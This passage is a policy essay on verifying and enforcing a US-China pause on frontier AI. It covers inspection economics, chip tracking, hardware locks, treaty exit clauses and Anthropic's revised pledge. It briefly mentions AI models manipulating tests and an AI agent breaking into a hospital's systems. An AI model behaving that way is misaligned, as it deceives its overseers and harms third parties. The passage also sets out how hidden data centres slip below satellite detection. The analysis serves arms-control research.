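The time available to respond also shrinks. Each country's compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more chips. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but the follower can close it faster.

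| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Chance of detection needed each month | Value to each country after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.1% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.2% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.5% | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months the value falls below 1, and both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The agreement can last until month 31.8 of a planned 36 if inspections cost half as much, but it can't start if they cost twice as much. If a country needs two months to restart its research, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 10.9. Committing both countries to the same safety research, and checking that they do it, extends the limit to 25.5 months because it makes the pause more valuable. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, which is more than three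 times as long as Gan's main example allows.

The more evenly matched the countries are, the less time there is to detect cheating. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at Gan's main estimate of inspection costs. If the countries are level, any secret progress immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so an agreement is possible only if winning requires a long lead. At the same inspection costs, it can last about a year if a 12-month lead is decisive, but it can't start if a six-month lead is enough.

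Gan chose the payoffs and costs himself, so the figures in months are illustrative. He also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in his own scenario a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still finish first. The payoffs also assume milder dangers than the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in his main scenario. With dangers that large, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart a deadly race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research would make the threat believable after 6.1 months, but inspections would become too expensive after 10.4, so an agreement on those terms would hold for only about four months.

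### What arms inspectors could see

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because seismometers couldn't reliably distinguish a small one from an earthquake, and the two superpowers couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Both then moved their testing underground, where they carried out most of the tests in their history.

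The 1972 SALT agreements froze the number of missile launchers because satellites could count them, but left both sides free to add warheads, which could not be counted from orbit. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

Nuclear safeguards work by tracking nuclear material. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors measure, seal and film it. The agency bases its inspection schedule on how quickly a country could turn the material into a bomb. It aims to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and missing low-enriched uranium within a year. But in the 1980s Iraq passed inspections of its declared material while running a secret weapons programme, and the agency later sought wider access to places that countries had not declared.

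In each case, negotiators limited what they could check, and competition continued in areas they couldn't monitor. For AI, advanced chips and large data centres are the easiest things to check. Better algorithms, which let a developer do more with the same chips, are the closest equivalent of the uncounted warheads.

### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing limits on AI chips. An inspectorate would have to monitor the chips in declared data centres, make sure new chips go only there, and find any chips already hidden.

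Monitoring declared chips looks feasible. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared training run to check that the results match. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power. Tracking new chips also looks feasible for now, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

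Hidden chips are the weak point in checking compliance. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

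Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the facility size below which a method of checking compliance stops working. For satellites, it is about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or equivalent computing power. A facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. One automated classifier of satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones.

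The table shows how much a hidden facility could do. It assumes that each H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated maximum. The draft superintelligence treaty would ban training that uses more than 10^24 calculations, and the table takes this as the limit. The last column uses an estimate in Nautilus that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Astra's chips were probably faster than H100s, so the true times in that column would be longer.

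| H100s | What is visible from outside | Time to reach the treaty's limit | Time to repeat Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 5 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital | 4 weeks | 40 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 10 months | 400 years |

Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of catching a country that tried to build a new frontier model in secret, but little chance of catching one that went over the draft treaty's limit. The limit is low to keep a wide margin of safety. The lower it is, the more the treaty depends on a complete count of chips at the start.

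A government could make the search harder by hiding chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although those at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They note that their 10,000 figure for satellites comes from a single analysis of public images, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

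### Building the limit into the chip

In *Part III* of their series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that each AI chip should carry a second, secure processor. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed, or block computations that broke the rules. Two rival blocs could each supply one such processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's design.

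An international body would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If it tested one device in a thousand and a country had tampered with 1,000 devices, it would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. The chance would be only about 10 per cent if the country had tampered with 100 devices, but detection would be almost certain with 10,000. Sampling therefore protects well against secret training, which takes thousands of chips. It does little against theft, because one compromised device could be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system, according to Aarne and Petrie. The guarantees also provide no information about chips made without the extra processor, which today are nearly all chips.

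A "hardwired pause" would go further and stop production of chips that can train new models. More than two dozen researchers proposed it in a working paper in October 2026. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explain in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that factories would make only inference chips, which can run existing models. Some of these chips would have an approved model built permanently into their circuits. Companies would phase out their older chips, and people would keep using today's AI. The pause could last a decade or more.

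Such a pause would stop the growth in available training compute that causes Gan's shrinking window. But it could slow the response to cheating. A country that had scrapped its training chips might need years to replace them, and in Gan's example even a two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months. A country that hid some chips would have a large advantage over one that had complied. The order and speed of the phase-out would therefore matter a lot, and each country would want to see the other's old chips destroyed or locked away before giving up its own.

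The plan's supporters argue that cheaters would leave records. Fithian, a statistician, tells Nautilus that businesses report expensive chips to the tax authorities because they would otherwise lose large deductions. Such records could help catch private companies, but not a state that runs its own secret project. He also says that OpenAI has more hardware than all of China. If so, China would have more foreign hardware to check than the United States would, and more reason to demand a thorough count.

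Eichengreen and colleagues concede in Mint that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, and that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists. They expect countries to comply because countries that deal with each other repeatedly would lose more later than they would gain now by breaking the agreement. But Fithian says the verification tools are still in development, and the plan assumes that each country will pause only if it can confirm that the other has.

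### Algorithmic progress

Every method that counts chips gets weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose again that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds each year. A task that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. After a little over two years, it would need too few chips for satellites to detect reliably. For that to take ten years, the annual saving would have to fall from 67 to 21 per cent.

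A pause would slow this progress, because researchers need chips to test new ideas, but nobody knows by how much. Some ideas need only small experiments, and researchers could use approved models on inference chips to help develop new ideas. The hardwired pause doesn't prevent either, so its supporters say its length depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

The draft superintelligence treaty's ban on some of this research could fail the way the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did. The convention has no inspections, partly because a weapons laboratory can look much like a medical one. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for almost two decades.

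AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies. The inspectors could watch staff at work and have read-only access to internal messages, code and records of chip use. That might let them verify limits that can't be checked by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Companies already run similar monitoring for their own security.

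Inspectors with that much access would also learn how the models work. A follower that makes much of its progress by copying the leader could learn the leader's methods directly from the inspections, so the leader would lose part of its advantage by proving that it had complied. Companies could limit this loss by having inspectors from neutral countries examine the most sensitive code, if both governments trusted them. Inspectors at known companies would still miss a project that a government had never declared. An agreement that limited research would need both inspections and the search for chips, because each would catch violations that the other missed.

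### The US-China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to any checks. Their teams discussed AI alongside trade in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It also announced a channel for the two sides to tell each other about AI incidents. The announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

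There is no public confirmation that the dialogue held a formal session in November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After Trump and Xi met there, however, the result Bessent described was an understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents' discussion of AI is some evidence of progress, but it isn't the technical exchange that verification would need.

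War on the Rocks classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. Neither includes verification or enforcement, and neither limits what either country develops. Some Cold War precedents are encouraging. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. President Obama used a later version in 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. But such measures are easy to abandon, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

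An incident channel would do little to speed up detection, because a cheating country wouldn't report itself. But it could reduce the damage from false alarms. Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into a hospital's computers in the other. A quick explanation might convince the victim that this was an accident, like the attack on Hugging Face, rather than deliberate. An agreement on pacing would also benefit if governments could ask about a suspicious data centre before deciding to restart their own research.

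Even this limited use requires preparation at home. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. The Trump administration has told the companies in its voluntary accord to report incidents, so the United States has started on the first step. If the two countries also agreed on common tests for new models, inspectors under a later treaty would at least have an accepted way to measure what they found.

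## Keeping a promise after circumstances change

Inspectors can show that a country is keeping its promise today, but not that it will still want to keep it next year. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best to announce now but best to abandon later, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to live there announces that it won't build flood defences. People build houses there anyway because they expect the government to give in, and it does, since protecting the houses once they are built costs less than losing them.

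An AI agreement could fail in the same way. Suppose the leading country promises a follower 3 units of its 10-unit prize if the follower stops racing. The follower's restraint is worth 4 units to the leader, so the deal would leave the leader 1 unit better off. But once the leader has won, it gains nothing by handing over the 3 units. The follower foresees this and keeps racing.

Circumstances can also change unexpectedly, for example if a third country suddenly catches up. A good agreement would bind a government that is merely tempted to keep the money, but allow flexibility in a real emergency. Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart, because a government that only wants to keep the money will also say that circumstances have changed.

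### Ways to make a promise hold

A commitment device makes a promise impossible to break or leaves whoever breaks it worse off. The most common one is reputation. Suppose the country leading in AI would save 3 by not paying what it promised, but would lose later deals with other countries worth 1 a year. The loss outweighs the saving only if there is more than a 75 per cent chance each year that such deals will still be on offer. A country that had just won the AI race might not need those deals.

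A legal obligation is stronger when a court can enforce it, as it can with a company's contract. A government can also write its promise into domestic law, so that breaking it requires a new vote in the legislature.

Parties can also make changes they can't easily reverse. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers scrapped ships named in the text, and any that reversed course would have needed years to replace them. Replacing training chips with inference-only chips would be similarly hard to reverse.

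A state can back its promise with money that it loses if it cheats, much as medieval rulers handed over their sons as hostages. In 1981 Iran and the United States agreed to put $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets into an account at a Dutch bank, from which a tribunal in The Hague paid American claims. In the example, a deposit slightly above 3 is enough to deter the leader from cheating if it is sure to lose the deposit by doing so. If the chance of losing it is one half, the deposit has to exceed 6. A deposit large enough to match the value of a decisive lead in AI may be more than any government would hand over.

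Governments tempted to break a promise can delegate the decision to a body that doesn't face the same temptation. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, because ministers who promise low inflation are tempted to cut rates before an election. An independent agency could decide when paused AI research may resume, though a powerful state could ignore it.

An automatic trigger takes effect unless someone stops it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a participating state complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto, which can normally block sanctions, could therefore only block the vote to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025 and the UN restored the sanctions, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

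### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 relied on both a trigger and the company's reputation. It defined capability levels and the safety measures each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February. It separates what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low from what Anthropic plans to do itself. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

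The policy's explanation is a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on many developers rather than one. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, gave Time a similar explanation. Gan's model only partly supports this reasoning. In the model, a developer that restrains itself alone gives up most of its chance of winning the prize and reduces the danger much less than a common rule would, but the reduction is still considerable.

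Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post pointed to an earlier article that described such commitments as a promise to delay AI development if needed, and thought it would be odd if that had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

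The criticism was mostly about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer value safety promises from AI developers. Critics also ask why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, said he had never believed in the policy. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.

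The change looks more like time inconsistency than a response to an unforeseen event. The pledge required little sacrifice in 2023, when the dangerous levels were still some way off, and would have required much more in 2026. It was also foreseeable that rivals might not follow. A promise to pause if the other leading developers did so too would have been easier to keep, at least in an assurance game. Karnofsky's post discusses the worry that dropping the pledge signals that Anthropic would be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Such a signal would make an agreement harder to reach, because rivals who doubt that Anthropic will hold back have less reason to hold back themselves. Anthropic later delayed training its next model, which is some evidence that it will still slow down without a pledge.

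### Does international law change what states do?

States also make promises that they can later revise. Legal scholars disagree about how much it matters whether a promise is legally binding. Andrew Guzman argues in *How International Law Works* (2008) that reputation, reciprocity and retaliation make states comply. A state that breaks its word damages its reputation and gets less in return for its next promise. Its partners may stop complying too (reciprocity), and they may also punish it even though doing so harms them (retaliation).

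Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner are more sceptical in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They argue that states comply out of self-interest, because their interests happen to coincide, a stronger state coerces them, or they gain from coordinating or from repeated cooperation. They think that repeated cooperation works mostly between pairs of states, and that large treaties seldom make states act against their interests. They also doubt that a state has a single reputation for obeying the law, since it might be reliable on trade but not on arms.

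Guzman, Goldsmith and Posner all assume that states are self-interested, but they disagree about how much a state loses in negotiations with others when it breaks a legal promise. Suppose a state would gain 5 by cheating and lose 4 from its treaty partner's response. It would come out ahead by cheating, but if breaking the promise would also lose it 2 in negotiations with others, it complies. Guzman thinks this extra loss is often large enough to matter, while Goldsmith and Posner think it is usually small.

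The evidence on whether treaties make states keep their promises is mixed because states choose which treaties to join. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were less likely to restrict them. In 2005 Jana von Stein found that much of the difference arose because the countries that accepted the rule were mostly ones that would have complied anyway.

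The disagreement matters less for an agreement between the United States and China. Goldsmith and Posner accept that two states can cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, and Guzman expects law to have the least influence where the stakes are highest. If a country would gain 50 instead of 5 by secretly resuming AI research, losing an extra 2 in reputation would hardly affect its decision, and the other side's ability to respond would matter much more.

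### What a treaty adds to a handshake

Sam Altman thinks Trump and Xi could make a deal on AI with "a one-page document", according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Political understandings like this are quick to make and can last for a while. The United States never ratified the 1979 SALT II treaty, but it and the Soviet Union largely kept to its limits until 1986. Either side could have dropped the limits without breaking the law.

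Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty if the treaty provides for it or every party consents. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state generally can't leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A fundamental change of circumstances justifies leaving only if the parties didn't foresee it, the original circumstances were essential to their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify. That argument would be weak if the negotiators had discussed the possibility, because they would then have foreseen it.

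In the United States, a treaty also needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. The New START nuclear treaty passed by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, while a treaty banning all nuclear tests failed in 1999. Winning such a vote shows that a government's promise has support beyond one party. But presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

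Dodge and Hochberg object that domestic law would hold the United States, but not China, to an AI treaty. The Communist Party controls China's courts, so this is a good reason not to rely on courts for enforcement. It is a weaker objection to a treaty whose inspections would let the United States respond quickly if China cheated.

Exit clauses usually require notice, which gives the other parties time to respond. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it reversed its decision before the notice period ended and stayed for almost ten years. Notice helps less if a country can use the time to prepare for a race.

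### When to let a country off

A rigid rule is easy to check, but countries may abandon it in an emergency. A loose rule lasts through emergencies but achieves little. Suppose complying costs a country 2 in a normal year and 12 in an emergency year, quitting the agreement costs 10, and each year has a one in ten chance of an emergency. Under a rigid rule the country quits in the first emergency, so it has a 41 per cent chance of leaving within five years.

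An escape clause could let the country suspend its obligations for a year at a price. The table shows what it would do.

| Price of suspending | In a normal year | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspends | Suspends |
| 5 | Complies | Suspends |
| 15 | Complies | Quits |

The price has to be between 2 and 10, so that suspending is worth it only in an emergency. Nobody then has to prove that the emergency is real. World trade rules work in roughly the same way. A country may temporarily protect an industry from a surge of imports, but its trading partners can ask for compensation and, after a time, raise their own tariffs.

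Escape clauses like those in trade agreements would work badly for AI. A government can remove a tariff after an emergency, but it can't undo what its developers learned during a year of unrestricted research. If that research caused a catastrophe, no payment would compensate the other members. An AI agreement might therefore let a country exceed a limit only by as much as the emergency requires, and only with inspectors present.

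### Four designs

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that relies mainly on delegation. Developers could train models above a set amount of compute only under strict oversight, including audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable, so the treaty would adapt to new evidence without being renegotiated. Its weakness is that tests can't yet certify that a model is safe, as Britain's own institute has said, so the institutes would have to use judgement. Each institute would also belong to a government that might want a lenient judgement.

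The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a much more rigid agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt dangerous development until it can proceed safely, possibly for decades. A related text published to accompany a book, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, contains detailed terms for enforcement and withdrawal. This treaty would last indefinitely, and any member could block an amendment to its main articles. The head of the treaty's agency could tighten the compute limits immediately if delay were dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council approved it.

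A member could leave this treaty on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During those months it would have to give up or destroy its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, so the right to leave would be worth very little. A country that left could still face "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Members would have to try sanctions and similar measures first unless time was short, and they would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike.

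These terms would work against a small country, but they have a time-inconsistency problem of their own. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Either could threaten to bomb the other's data centres to deter cheating, but carrying out the threat could start a nuclear war, so the other side might not believe it. A government determined to leave would also be unlikely to hand over its chips first.

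Finke asks how a limit should end. None of the eight environmental and arms agreements he reviews specifies when its purpose would be fulfilled. He judges possible conditions for ending a limit mainly by how accurately they reflect whether AI has become safe to develop, then by how much freedom they leave governments, how easy they are to verify and whether they have a precedent.

These aims conflict. An expiry date is easy to verify, but developers could prepare for a burst of training on the day the limit ends. A period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to verify, but it is weak evidence that stronger models are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. Agreement among experts would reflect the danger better, but governments might not accept their judgement.

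Finke therefore recommends a limit on compute for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or end the agreement. A country that wanted to race could end the agreement by refusing both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests that only a chosen subset of members might need to agree, which would stop less important members from blocking a decision, but the largest members could still do so.

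Finke would let members leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and he wants members to be able to respond before an outsider catches up. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would allow no withdrawal. MIRI's 12-month period is longer to give inspectors time to disarm a country that leaves.

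Wagman, who chaired the FATF's risk group, wants governments to agree in advance on when to slow AI development instead of negotiating a permanent limit on its pace. Her warning signs include rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, sharp advances towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual increases in chip use. When these signs indicate that a dangerous capability is developing faster than safeguards, specified development steps would slow or pause. She accepts that verification will never be perfect, but wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that it makes sense to comply.

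Her plan requires less of governments now, because nobody has to slow down until a warning sign appears. But Anthropic's policy also tied a pause to future capabilities, and the company dropped that commitment before it had to pause. Governments would be tempted to do the same as the warning signs came closer. They could reduce that temptation by rehearsing small pauses early, when they have little to lose by stopping, and by making each pause start automatically unless both sides vote against it.

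### Whether a treaty is likely at all

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and concluded that the United States and China won't reach an AI treaty on the present course. On Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect that a serious AI accident will instead bring Trump and Xi to negotiate. Jeremie's example is a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. He says the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped doesn't exist yet. The brothers want the United States to prepare its means of enforcement now.

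The Senate is a serious obstacle, but it doesn't rule out a binding agreement. In 1972 Congress approved the freeze on missile launchers by simple majorities in both houses, without the two-thirds Senate vote that a formal treaty needs. The US government could use the same procedure for AI.

In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, Albertson (2026) argues that formal nuclear agreements remain useful between rivals that deeply distrust each other, even though Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026. He would now put inspections and information exchange ahead of numerical limits. His argument supports starting an AI agreement with checks, although he also describes Russia and China as unwilling partners.

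Others would rather not have a treaty. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues for talks and voluntary norms because these don't require the United States to hold back when China might not. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the talks to take at least one to two years and not to produce a single arms-control treaty, partly because neither government yet has a body with clear authority to judge the risks of frontier AI.

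Seth Center, who led the American side in the 2024 AI talks with China, says the Chinese delegation did not take the risks seriously and sought a geopolitical advantage. He adds in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that China's leaders discuss safety a little more openly. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University says in the Hindustan Times article that concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis", much as the Harris brothers expect.

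Waiting for an accident is dangerous, since the first large one might leave nobody able to negotiate. Even after a smaller accident, the two presidents would have to act quickly, and a hurried promise without inspections would be easy to break once the fear had passed. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet, but they want the text and the verification methods ready for when it does.
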